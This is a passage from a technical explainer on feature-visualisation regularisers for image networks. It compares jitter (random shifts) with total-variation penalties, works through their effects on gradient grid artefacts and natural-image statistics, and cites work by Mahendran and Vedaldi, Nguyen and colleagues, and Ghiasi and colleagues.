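To handle the edges of a shifted image, Mahendran and Vedaldi optimise a canvas slightly larger than the network's input and pass the network a different crop each time. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) uses a canvas of 272 × 272 pixels for a network that takes 227 × 227, which gives 46 possible positions in each direction. Pixels near the edge of the canvas appear in fewer crops, so the border develops more slowly than the centre. A corner pixel lies in only one of the 2,116 possible crops, while the central 182 × 182 pixels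 lie in all of them.

The DeepDream program, as copied in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, wraps the image round instead. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the image keeps its size and every pixel takes part in every step. After the gradient step, the program shifts everything back. But while the image is shifted, its original left and right edges meet up to 32 pixels inside the frame, and the network responds to this artificial seam. The program also divides each gradient by its average absolute size, so that the step after every shift changes the pixels by the same amount on average.

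Lucid, the software library published with *Feature Visualization*, pads the image before shifting it. The padding prevents artefacts at the edges. The article's recipe adds 16 pixels of padding, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales and rotates it slightly, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and then crops off the padding.

### Grid patterns in the gradient

The cancellation depends on how a network skips positions. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so it places each filter at every fourth pixel. On the backward pass, the gradient at each position returns through the filter to the 11 × 11 pixels beneath it. These patches overlap unevenly. Along a row, three of every four pixels lie under three filter positions and the fourth lies under two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels lie under nine positions and others under four. If all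 the weights and gradients were equal, some pixels would get more than twice the gradient of others, in a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain this effect in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. They mainly discuss networks that generate images by deconvolution, in which each value in a small grid adds to a square of values in a larger one. When the width of the squares is not a multiple of the stride, they overlap unevenly and can produce a checkerboard pattern. The backward pass of a convolutional layer is the same operation, so gradients can show the same pattern. A width that is a multiple of the stride does not guarantee an even result, because the learned weights can still favour some pixels. This often happened in image generators with even overlap, although their artefacts seemed milder.

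Pooling layers add further patterns. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood, and which value is largest depends on the image, so the resulting pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues saw such disorganised fine patterns alongside the regular ones and believed max pooling caused them. In AlexNet, successive pooling layers also widen the spacing between positions from 4 pixels to 8, 16 and finally 32, so the gradient for a late unit can contain grids at several scales.

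Two of their demonstrations give evidence about what causes the grids. In the first, they ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position and got severe artefacts, then moved the network to a different position at each step and got weaker ones. They credit Tyka with pointing out the connection. The second used a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator with gradients from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, and a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. The second demonstration is better evidence that strides cause the grids because it changes the stride itself. They judged both comparisons by eye and did not measure how much of the pattern disappeared.

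### Averaging shifted gradients

Suppose a unit adds up every fourth pixel of a row, x₀ + x₄ + x₈ + …. Its gradient is 1 at those pixels and 0 everywhere else, so gradient ascent without shifts turns a grey row into a row of bright dots. When the image shifts by one pixel, the unit adds up x₁ + x₅ + x₉ + …, and those pixels get the gradient instead. If the shift takes the values 0 to 3 equally often, every pixel's average gradient is ¼, and the row brightens evenly instead of forming dots.

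The same reasoning applies wherever the unit behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels. Let g(j) be its gradient at pixel j without any shift. A shift of τ moves the gradient by τ pixels, so the average over T shifts is

ḡ(j) = [ g(j) + g(j − 1) + … + g(j − T + 1) ] / T.

This is a moving average over T pixels. If a pattern repeats every P pixels and P divides T, any T neighbouring pixels contain a whole number of repeats. The moving average is then the same everywhere and the pattern vanishes. For other periods, the fraction of a wave that remains is

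|sin(πT/P)| / (T sin(π/P)).

With T = 4, jitter removes waves with periods of 2 and 4 pixels. It leaves 65% of an 8-pixel wave, 91% of a 16-pixel wave and nearly all of a 100-pixel wave. Odena and colleagues describe a similar rule for the smoothing layers at the end of image generators. These layers can remove patterns whose period divides the filter's width, but they only reduce others.

These figures assume the search uses every shift equally often, but it draws shifts at random. After n steps, a wave that should cancel completely typically retains about 1/√n of the strength it would have had without jitter. Mahendran and Vedaldi use 300 steps, which leaves about 6%. By default, DeepDream takes only ten steps at each of four image sizes, so about a third of the wave's strength remains within one size. Odena and colleagues point to other ways DeepDream makes artefacts cancel, such as working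 at several scales and optimising many features at once.

### How far to shift

Mahendran and Vedaldi set T to the whole number closest to a quarter of the layer's stride. The table gives the share of a wave that survives the averaging when T follows this rule in AlexNet, with a column for each of the four spacings that occur in the network. A dash means the gradient for the layers in that row does not pass through a layer with that spacing.

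| AlexNet layers | Stride | T | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 | Period 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4 | 1 | 100% | – | – | – |
| First pooling to second convolution | 8 | 2 | 71% | 92% | – | – |
| Second pooling to fifth convolution | 16 | 4 | 0% | 65% | 91% | – |
| Last pooling to class scores | 32 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 90% |

For the class scores, jitter removes the grids of the first convolution and the first pooling layer but leaves most of the coarser ones. For the second convolution, it does not remove even the 4-pixel grid. The rule sets T = 1 for the first convolution, which allows only a shift of zero, so there is no jitter. T is always well below the stride, so at least 90% of the wave at the layer's own spacing remains.

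Other programs shift the image much further. DeepDream's default allows 65 positions along each axis, which, given enough steps, would leave only 1.5% of any wave with a period of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image twice, and the fractions of a wave that each shift retains multiply. Ignoring the rotation and rescaling between them, the two shifts together retain about 3% of a 16-pixel wave and 52% of a 32-pixel wave.

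Mahendran and Vedaldi do not justify the quarter, but they probably chose it because they often work with responses tied to a position. For a neuron in the first layer, averaging the gradient over many shifts would blur its filter, and the positive and negative weights of an edge filter would cancel along with the grid. In inversion, the target representation records what the photograph contains at each position, and a shift of a full stride would move everything to the neighbouring position. DeepDream adds up the responses of a whole layer, and *Feature Visualization* mostly uses whole channels. An object that moves 20 pixels still activates the same channel at another position, so a wide range of shifts does less harm.

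### A requirement on the response

Total variation depends only on the image, not on the network or unit being studied, so researchers can use it to describe which images are probable. Jitter doesn't give an image a value that is independent of the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi count it among their regularisers but call its form implicit, since it changes the term in the objective that contains the network.

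It is possible to write jitter as a penalty by taking the difference between the ordinary activation and the average one:

R_J(x) = a(x) − E_τ[ a(jitter(x; τ)) ].

Subtracting R_J(x) from a(x) gives exactly the jitter objective. The penalty measures how much shifting an image reduces the activation, and it depends on the network, the unit and the range of shifts. It can be negative if the image starts out badly aligned with the grid. In the probabilistic reading, jitter therefore changes the part that stands for p(y | x) and leaves the prior p(x) unchanged. If a unit's activation never changed under shifts, R_J would be zero for every image, and static that activated the unit strongly would still be a good solution.

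For the unit that adds up every fourth pixel, a row of n pixels with a dot of brightness 1 at each of the unit's pixels gives an activation of n/4, while a flat row of brightness ¼ gives n/16. Under jitter both average n/16, so the dots lose their advantage but are no worse than the flat row. True total variation is about n/2 for the dots and zero for the flat row, so penalising it favours the flat row for any unit. Jitter stops the unit from adding a grid but does not erase one that is already there, so fine noise in the random starting image can survive a search that uses jitter alone. Even a penalty on squared pixel values breaks the tie, because the squares add up to n/4 for the dots and only n/16 for the flat row.

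*Feature Visualization* classifies jitter as a transformation robustness method, a separate family from total variation and blurring. These methods look for images that still strongly activate a unit after small random transformations. The article reports that even small transformations are very effective for images, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) state the hypothesis behind such methods as applied to class scores: different views of the same image should get similar scores for the target class. This relies on knowledge about how the right answer behaves when an image changes, such as that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after moving five pixels, but not on knowledge about which images are common. The hypothesis is less secure for units in the middle of a network, some of which may depend on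 position.

### Why shifting sharpens an image

The moving average blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels, yet Mahendran and Vedaldi report that jitter gives crisper images, particularly in activation maximisation. In their example, which uses AlexNet's class score for "tree frog", jitter produced larger and crisper structures. Nguyen and colleagues also describe images made with jitter as often crisp and high-resolution.

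A unit that behaves like a fixed weighted sum has the same gradient for every image, so the whole gradient is tied to the grid and gets averaged. In a deep network, part of the gradient depends on the content of the image. If an image contains the outline of a frog, the network's filters can detect the outline at many positions. When the image shifts, the response and the gradient shift with it, so after the program shifts the gradient back, it lines up with the same outline as before. Averaging preserves this part of the gradient, however sharp it is.

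We can see this in numbers by replacing the unit that adds up pixels with one that detects edges. This unit sums the squared differences between two neighbouring pixels at every fourth position. Without jitter, a step of height 1 has an activation of 1 if it falls on one of these pairs and zero otherwise, so the search can build edges only at every fourth position. With jitter over four shifts, the step has an average activation of 0.25 wherever it falls, while a ramp of ten steps of 0.1 has an average of only 0.025. The sharp step therefore activates the jittered unit ten times as much as the ramp does, but it also incurs ten times the quadratic total-variation penalty. Jitter removes the unit's dependence on the grid without weakening its preference for sharp edges over ramps.

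Mahendran and Vedaldi give a similar but shorter explanation. Early layers discard most positions, and jitter counteracts this by "interpolating between pixels in back-propagation". Without jitter, the quadratic penalty fills in the pixels where the network's gradient is weak, which blurs them. Jitter lets the network's response influence more of those pixels directly, so less of the image depends on the penalty.

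The same property lets some unwanted patterns through. Suppose a unit divides a row into blocks of four pixels and adds up the largest value in each block, as a max-pooling layer might. If every fourth pixel in the row is bright, each block holds exactly one bright pixel whatever the shift. Those pixels receive the entire gradient at every step, so jitter doesn't spread it. The dots are tied to the image and no longer to the grid. This may be one reason Odena and colleagues found that jitter reduced the artefacts in DeepDream without removing them.

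Something similar may have happened in the network VGG-VD-16, whose first filters are only 3 pixels wide and have a stride of 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found many tiny blobs in its visualisations, even with jitter and a smoothness penalty, and suggested that the blobs strongly activate those first filters. A small filter applied at every pixel responds to a blob wherever it lies, so shifting the image does not discourage blobs.

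According to Nguyen and colleagues, jitter also leaves large-scale faults in the image, such as unnatural colours and repeated fragments that never form a coherent whole. This follows from the objective, because a shift changes neither the colours of an image nor the arrangement of its parts. A picture of five ostrich heads and no body is therefore about as stable under shifts as a picture of one complete ostrich.

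### Vision transformers

Vision transformers treat position differently from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, often 16 or 32 pixels wide, and uses the same weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers. It adds a code for the patch's position, and later layers pass information between patches through an operation called attention.

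Cutting the image into patches amounts to a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width. Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the filter positions cannot overlap unevenly as they do in AlexNet's first layer. The weights still vary within a patch, and the gradient passes back through them, so it can contain a pattern that repeats with every patch and breaks at the borders. Shifting the image by 5 pixels moves content across the borders of every patch. Shifting it by exactly one patch width divides the content in the same way but gives each piece a new position code. Averaging over both kinds of shift favours images that activate the unit however the patches divide them.

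*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) uses shifts of up to 32 pixels in both directions. This is two patch widths in its main network, ViT-B16, so the range includes every alignment between the image and the patches. The rule of a quarter of the stride would allow shifts of at most 3 pixels. Each of the 400 steps averages over eight copies of the image, each with its own random shift, colour change and noise, so one search uses about 3,200 shifts instead of 400. The noise fades to nothing by the end, and the search also includes a weak total-variation penalty.

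They used this method to visualise features in 38 models. Their objective adds up one feature over all the patches, which suits wide shifts because the content can activate the feature in any patch. The method also relies on responses that move with the content, and they found signs of this in every layer except the last. For example, one feature produced a picture that looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the feature was active in the patches that showed gravel but not in those that showed the lizard. They did not shift the photographs to test this directly, and pictures made with the whole combination cannot show how much jitter contributes by itself.

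*Plug-In Inversion*, an earlier paper by the same group, uses no total variation or other explicit penalties. It combines jitter with random colour changes and starts from a small central patch that it gradually enlarges. Ghiasi and colleagues made one image per class for a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches and had other networks classify the results. These networks assigned the intended class to 77.0% of the images, compared with 35.2% for images from a method that penalised pixel size and total variation. For ResMLP, which also works on patches but has no attention, the figure was 49.2%, compared with 51.3% for the method with penalties. Requiring an image to withstand random changes can thus replace an explicit penalty in some networks, but it gave no advantage for ResMLP, and the test does not isolate the effect of the shifts.

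The patch grid cannot by itself explain why some units give much clearer pictures than others. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues applied their method to keys, queries and values, three lists of numbers that the attention layers compute for each patch. High-frequency patterns dominated the resulting pictures. Features from the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately after attention, gave much clearer pictures, although the gradient passed back through the same patches and the search used the same shifts. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to crowding, since keys, queries and values have only 768 numbers per patch to encode many concepts, while the feed-forward layers have 3,072. They did not test this explanation separately.

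## How are the two used together, and what does each contribute?

In each search step, jitter gives the network a randomly shifted crop of the image, and the network returns a gradient for that crop. The total variation penalty applies to the whole unshifted image. The penalty reduces fine noise of any origin, while jitter cancels grid patterns that the penalty only makes fainter. Two groups compared the methods by eye and disagreed about which matters more.

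### The search, step by step

Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image that minimises

R_α(x) + Rᵦ(x) + C · ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀).

Rᵦ is the total-variation penalty, R_α is a penalty on large pixel values, and ℓ is the term that involves the network. A larger C gives the network more influence and the two penalties less. The search runs as follows:

1. Fill a canvas slightly larger than the network's input with random noise.
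2. Draw a random shift and cut the corresponding crop out of the canvas.
3. Pass the crop through the network, backpropagate, and assign the gradient to the canvas pixels that the crop came from.
4. Compute the gradient of the total-variation penalty over the whole canvas.
5. Compute the gradient of the pixel-range penalty, which pulls extreme pixels back towards the training average.
6. Add up the gradients, move each pixel by a step that adapts to its recent gradients, and pull back any pixel that exceeds a fixed limit.
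7. Go back to step 2 with a new shift.

Activation maximisation stops after 300 rounds, while inversion runs for another 50 without jitter. Nearly all the computing time goes into step 3, because the penalties take little time to compute. On an ordinary processor, producing a picture took a few seconds for an early layer and a few minutes for a late one.

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
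| C | 1 | Weight of the network's term |
| α | 6 | Exponent of the pixel-range penalty |
| β | 2 | Exponent of the total-variation penalty |
| B | 80 | Typical size of a pixel's colour values |
| B₊ | 2B = 160 | Largest size allowed |
| V | B/6.5 ≈ 12.3 | Typical steepness |
| T | A quarter of the stride | Possible shifts along each axis |
| η₀ | 0.01 · B²/α ≈ 10.7 | Initial step size |
| ρ | 0.9 | Share of the last movement that carries over |

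Only C changes from one use to another. To invert AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi set C to 300 up to the third convolution, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth and 1 for all later layers.

The random start has little effect on how well the search succeeds. Inverting 24 photographs from 24 different starts each gave a standard deviation in the matching error of about 0.02 or less for every value of C except 1.

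### Keeping pixel values in range

Total variation does not limit the overall brightness of an image, so the search needs a second penalty. Let s be the size of a pixel's colour, √(r² + g² + b²), where r, g and b are differences from the training average. The penalty R_α is the average of (s/B)⁶ over all pixels, or infinite if s exceeds 2B at any pixel.

With B = 80, a pixel of size 40 contributes 0.016 to the sum behind this average, a typical pixel of size 80 contributes 1, a pixel of size 120 contributes 11.4, and one at the limit of 160 contributes 64. The penalty therefore hardly affects ordinary colours and acts strongly on extreme ones. Simonyan and colleagues' squared penalty would give 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 for the same pixels, so it fades moderate colours along with extreme ones.

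Mahendran and Vedaldi found that pixels tended to saturate when they used a hard limit without the gradual penalty. Their 2014 formula penalised red, green and blue separately, which might have slightly biased the colours. The newer formula depends only on s, so it treats all hues alike.

The penalty also helps in networks with normalisation layers. These layers cancel any overall change in contrast, so the network's output alone cannot determine what contrast the image should have.

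### Why every term is scaled to about 1

The three terms have unrelated units. Changing the brightness scale from 0–255 to 0–1 divides a quadratic total-variation penalty by 65,025. Averaging over the pixels of a 227 × 227 image instead of summing divides it by another 51,529. A weight that works with one scaling convention can therefore be useless with another.

Mahendran and Vedaldi divide each term by a typical value, so that it is about 1 for a reasonable picture. In inversion, the network's term is already a relative distance. They report that this scaling makes a very significant difference, because without it they had to tune the settings carefully for each kind of representation.

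With this scaling, the total-variation penalty discourages noise far more than the pixel-range penalty does. If the search starts from noise with the same overall contrast as a photograph, neighbouring pixels are unrelated, and their squared difference, summed over the three colours, averages 2B². The horizontal and vertical differences together average 4B². Dividing by V² gives 4 × 6.5² = 169, compared with about 1 for a photograph. If the noise is normally distributed, its pixel-range penalty is only about 4.

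Two details in the published formulas do not fit this scheme. For activation maximisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the activation by the highest value the unit reached on ImageNet's validation photographs, which would bring it to about 1. But the formula also divides by the squared width of the area that can influence the unit. For AlexNet's class scores this width is 355 pixels, so the activation would count about 126,000 times less than intended. The rule for the initial step size also omits the division by the number of pixels that appears in the penalties. Taken literally, the formulas would give the unit almost no influence and barely change the pixels. Anyone rebuilding the method should check the scaling against their released code.

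### How the step size adapts

The step size for each pixel is

η = 1 / (1/η₀ + √G),

where G is a running total of the pixel's recent squared gradients. Pixels with large gradients take smaller steps relative to their gradient, so a few strongly driven pixels do not run far ahead of the rest. The program then adds 90% of the pixel's previous movement. A push that keeps the same direction builds up to ten times the size of a single step, while one that reverses every round shrinks to about half a step.

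This momentum suits jitter. Each movement combines roughly the last ten shifts, so grid patterns partly cancel before they reach the image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi choose the initial step size by a rule of thumb. With only the pixel-range penalty, a step of B²/α, or about 1,067, would take a pixel of typical magnitude to zero in one iteration. They start with a hundredth of that.

### Do the penalties make pictures easier to read?

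Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research, some of whom were new to computer vision altogether. They reconstructed 25 photographs from four layers of AlexNet: the first pooling layer, the third convolution, the last pooling layer and the class scores. They made three versions of each reconstruction, one with no penalties, one with weak penalties (C = 100) and one with strong penalties (C = 1).

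Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, reconstructed from the same layer, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. There were 300 possible pairs, and each person's first five votes did not count. Using at least a weak penalty was always better than using none, and strong penalties were highly desirable for the deepest layers.

The study cannot separate the effect of total variation from that of the pixel-range penalty, because C changes the weight of both together. Total variation probably accounts for most of the benefit, since the other penalty has little effect on static. The study also gives no evidence about jitter, which is part of the network's term. Changing C does not switch jitter off, and even the version without penalties could include random shifts.

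The votes measured legibility, but a legible picture can still misrepresent what a layer has recorded. Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked the reconstructions by passing them back through the network. With a suitable C for each layer, the network usually gave more than 80% of them the same class as the original photograph. Strong penalties barely harm the match in deep layers, so they can make pictures from those layers much easier to read.

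Both tests used inversion, where the result can be compared with an original photograph. Participants did not judge any pictures made by activation maximisation, which have no original.

### What the penalty and the shifts each remove

The formulas for the two methods show roughly what each contributes. Suppose the gradient for one of AlexNet's class scores contains equally strong grid patterns with spacings of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The table gives each pattern's strength in the finished image as a fraction of the 32-pixel pattern's strength when only the penalty is used. These values are based on the assumptions that the unit behaves roughly like a weighted sum and that jitter uses all eight shifts equally often.

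| Spacing of the grid | Quadratic penalty alone | Penalty with jitter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 2% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | 7% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 25% | 16% |
| 32 pixels | 100% | 90% |

The total variation penalty suppresses the finest grids, and jitter removes what remains of them. Neither has much effect on the 32-pixel pattern, which is too coarse for the penalty and too wide for a shift of at most 7 pixels. Only the penalty removes noise in the random starting image.

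In one experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the penalties without jitter to invert histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description that records the directions of edges in small cells of an image. Their average error was 36.6%, compared with 60.1% for HOGgle, an earlier program built for the same task. HOGgle's developers had also tried a direct search and found it no better than their own program. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their success to the choice of regulariser and to exact gradients, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

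### Total variation without jitter, and jitter without total variation

Nguyen and colleagues compared several combinations on class scores in a close relative of AlexNet. After each step up the activation gradient, they ran 100 small steps of Rudin and colleagues' denoising method, which uses true total variation, to find an image close to the current one but with low total variation. They found that this was more flexible than a penalty inside the objective and gave slightly better results.

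With this stronger form of smoothing, total variation alone gave pictures as good as total variation with jitter, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that jitter made their pictures crisper. The exponent may explain the difference. True total variation blurs edges less than the quadratic penalty Mahendran and Vedaldi used, so jitter has less sharpness to restore. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

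They also tried replacing total variation with a Gaussian blur while keeping the jitter. The blur started wide and gradually narrowed during the search. This worked just as well as total variation with jitter, whereas the small, fixed blur used by Yosinski and colleagues had made the pictures too blurry.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that the wide blur helps the search find a better overall layout, narrowing the blur keeps it from spoiling the final picture, and jitter sharpens the details. A narrower blur preserves much more fine detail. A blur one pixel wide leaves 0.7% of a pattern that alternates at every pixel, while one half as wide leaves 29%.

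These results suggest that a search needs some form of smoothing early on, but not necessarily total variation. However, the results rest on visual judgement, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their experiments with total variation alone as preliminary.

### A comparison that favours jitter

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*. They visualised filters in networks that mark tumours in brain scans, and varied each regulariser separately. They tested jitter of 0 to 20 pixels and raised the total-variation weight from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ in factors of ten.

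In Natekar and colleagues' experiments, jitter had the largest effect. They report that shifts of only 2 or 3 pixels reduced fine noise and brought out clear shapes, although their examples skip from 1 pixel to 6. Raising the total-variation weight smoothed the picture and removed isolated specks but kept the boundaries of shapes. Their usual settings combined a weight of about 10⁻⁵ with shifts of about 8 pixels and rotations of about 10 degrees. They also used a penalty on pixel size and a regulariser that pulled the image towards the average brain scan.

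Their published total-variation formula adds up signed differences between neighbouring pixels, which would cancel everywhere except at the borders of the image. An absolute value or a square is presumably missing, so the exponent is unclear and the weight is hard to compare with those in other work.

The two groups may both be right about their own setups. Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the image thoroughly after every step, which left little noise for jitter to remove. If the penalty Natekar and colleagues used was weak relative to the gradient, it left more noise for jitter to remove. The two studies also used very different networks and images, so they are not enough on their own to rank the two regularisers.

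### The 2017 recipe

The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* uses random transformations and no total-variation penalty. It shifts the image randomly, rescales it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, and then shifts it randomly again.

The search runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that also adapts its step sizes, at a learning rate of 0.05. It uses a Fourier parameterisation, which takes over much of the penalty's role in discouraging fine patterns.

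Rotation and rescaling move pixels farther the more distant they are from the centre, while a shift moves every pixel by the same amount. Rotating by 5 degrees moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels, and rescaling by 5% moves it by 5 pixels. Both operations also have to compute values between the original pixel positions, usually by averaging neighbours, which weakens the finest patterns. The larger number of steps also helps, because after 2,560 random shifts about 2% of a pattern that should cancel remains, compared with 6% after 300.

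The Lucid library can switch penalties and transformations on separately. Two runs for the same GoogLeNet channel each take 2,048 steps on images 64 pixels wide. The first uses only penalties, with a weight of 0.25 on total variation, a weight of 0.05 on the distance from mid-grey, and a penalty that imitates blurring. The second uses only transformations, combining a one-pixel shift with rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to about 10%.

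Each run combines several methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effects of total variation and jitter. The first run also optimises the pixels directly, while the second keeps the Fourier parameterisation. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges a similar problem when comparing parameterisations, because the many settings make a really fair comparison hard. It reports that transformations suppress noise, and that combining them with the Fourier parameterisation improves the pictures further.

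### Recent practice

Ghiasi and colleagues still used a weak total-variation penalty in their 2022 study of vision transformers, and *SALVE* uses one alongside transformations very similar to those used in 2017. Its program pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 × 224.

Unlike Mahendran and Vedaldi, *SALVE* uses true total variation. It applies the search to features found in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, after a layer that averages over all positions in the image. The features therefore depend little on where an object lies, so random shifts do little harm. For a feature associated with golf balls, the search began with noise, then produced round shapes and finally a recognisable dimpled texture. The method description gives the penalty weights and the ranges of rotation and rescaling only as symbols,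 so another researcher would have to tune them again.

| Method | Smoothing | Shifts | Other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Quadratic penalty, scaled to about 1 | Up to 7 pixels for class scores | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Denoising with true total variation after each step | Any crop of a larger canvas | None |
| *Feature Visualization* | Fourier parameterisation, no penalty | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | Rescaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5 degrees |
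| Natekar and colleagues | Penalty with weight of about 10⁻⁵ | About 8 pixels | Rotation of about 10 degrees |
| *SALVE* | True total-variation penalty, weight not specified | 8 pixels | Rescaling and rotation, ranges not specified |

### Too little and too much smoothing

With too little smoothing, fine patterns dominate the picture. But Nguyen and colleagues found that too much smoothing, from a very strong total-variation term or a very wide blur, often gave a single blurry object in the middle.

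The formula for true total variation may explain why strong smoothing favours one object over several. The penalty on a flat shape is its contrast multiplied by the length of its outline. Four separate squares with sides of 50 pixels have a combined outline of 800 pixels, while one square with sides of 100 pixels covers the same area with an outline of 400, so merging the four at the same contrast halves the penalty. If the penalty's weight keeps rising, the penalty eventually exceeds the benefit of even a single object, and the picture goes blank.

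Nguyen and colleagues used this effect to avoid repeated fragments. Their method, center-biased regularization, starts with very strong smoothing to get one blurry object and then sharpens it.

The first three phases last 150 steps each. From one phase to the next, the smoothing becomes weaker, the learning rate falls from 11 to 6 to 1, and the canvas grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels. Random crops stay close to the centre. A fourth phase of 30 steps sharpens only the middle of the picture, and the last 10 steps allow shifts across the whole canvas. The result had far fewer repeated fragments, though the method doesn't guarantee a single object.

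### Choosing the range of shifts

If the range of random shifts is too small, coarse grid patterns survive. If it is too large for a unit tied to one position, many shifts move the pattern that activates the unit out of its view. The optimisation can then produce several copies of the pattern, so that one is in the right place more often. These extra copies result from the range of shifts, but a viewer could mistake them for part of what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the crops to the centre, which reduces the advantage of extra copies.

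A penalty weight is harder to reuse on another unit than a shift range in pixels, which carries over easily if the units have the same stride. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that different networks have very different ranges of activation, so they measured each unit's maximum on real photographs. Suppose one unit typically reaches 10 and another 200, and their gradients differ in the same proportion. With a fixed weight, the penalty is 20 times stronger relative to the first unit's gradient than to the second's. The first unit's picture may come out nearly blank and the second's full of noise, even though both units respond equally clearly to photographs.

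## How well do they stand in for natural images?

Total variation and jitter are only rough substitutes for natural images. In its quadratic form, the total variation penalty reflects how contrast in photographs is divided between broad and fine patterns, but it contains no information about edges, objects or colours. Searches that use both methods therefore still produce images unlike any real photograph, such as an ostrich with several heads. The methods also suppress some features of real photographs, including fine texture.

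### Two regularities of photographs

In photographs, power (the squared strength of a wave) falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so a wave half as long has about a quarter of the power. White noise has the same average power at every frequency. Field (1987) reported the inverse-square pattern in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* for six black-and-white scenes from England and Greece. He chose scenes without buildings or roads and warned that such a small sample might be biased.

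The inverse-square rule means that detail is spread evenly over sizes. An image has room for four times as many waves between 25 and 50 pixels long as between 50 and 100 pixels. Under the rule, the shorter waves have a quarter of the power each, on average, so the two groups have the same total. Enlarging or shrinking a photograph therefore changes its statistics very little. Huang and Mumford discuss this near scale-invariance in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models* (1999), using much larger collections of calibrated photographs.

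Most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are almost equal in brightness because they belong to the same surface, but a few differ greatly because an outline runs between them. A review by Srivastava, Lee and colleagues (2002) describes the result: a histogram of the differences has a sharper peak at zero than a bell curve and many more extreme values.

Each exponent β in the total-variation penalty implies a different histogram of pixel differences. If a difference d has probability proportional to exp(−λ|d|^β), then β = 2 gives a bell curve, β = 1 gives a two-sided exponential curve, and lower values give even sharper peaks and heavier tails. The table compares three exponents for the horizontal differences in a 227 × 227 image. It treats the differences as independent and gives all three curves the same standard deviation.

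| Exponent | Differences within a tenth of a standard deviation | Expected number beyond five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 8% | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 13% | 44 |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 260 |

With β = 2, a difference of five standard deviations between neighbouring pixels would appear in about one image in 30. A single photograph of a dark object against the sky can contain hundreds of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 to avoid spikes. This made their search work, but it describes photographs less accurately.

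### The quadratic penalty as a distribution of images

The quadratic penalty describes the power of photographs much better than it describes their differences. Since a penalty R(x) amounts to assuming that images have probability proportional to exp(−R(x)), the frequency form of the penalty gives

p(x) ∝ exp( −(λ/N) Σ w(ω) |X(ω)|² ),

where N is the number of pixels, X(ω) is the strength of a wave and w(ω) is its weight in the penalty, which is close to ω² for all but the shortest waves. This is a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions, in which every wave varies independently of the others. The average power of each wave is

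N / (2λ w(ω)) ≈ N / (2λ ω²).

The quadratic penalty implies a distribution over images in which power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as it does in photographs. The match is weakest for the finest patterns. A pattern that alternates at every pixel has a weight of 4 in the penalty, whereas an exact inverse-square law would require 9.9, so the distribution gives it about 2.5 times as much power as that law would. A uniform change in brightness has a weight of zero, so the distribution treats all overall brightnesses as equally probable.

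To draw a random image from this distribution, a program generates white noise, splits it into waves, divides each wave by the square root of its weight and adds the waves back together. The result looks like clouds, with soft blobs of every size and no outlines. It has about as much power at each frequency as a natural image, but its waves are aligned at random. A sharp outline needs waves of many lengths to line up, and the formula has no term for this alignment.

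Lower exponents reward this kind of alignment, as the scrambled step showed earlier, but they don't describe objects either. Suppose the differences between neighbouring pixels in a row that crosses a face are shuffled. The rises and falls that marked the nose and cheeks are still there, but they no longer outline anything. Whatever the value of β, shuffling doesn't change the penalty, because it adds up the differences regardless of their order.

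The search also returns a peak of the distribution rather than a random sample from it. If the unit's gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, the quadratic penalty divides each wave's amplitude by about the square of its frequency, so power falls as the fourth power of frequency. A 10-pixel wave then has about a hundredth of the amplitude of a 100-pixel wave, compared with a tenth in a typical photograph. The finished picture is therefore softer than a photograph, even though the prior has nearly the right power law. Only a gradient that grows in proportion to frequency would reproduce a photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail.

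### Comparing gradient histograms

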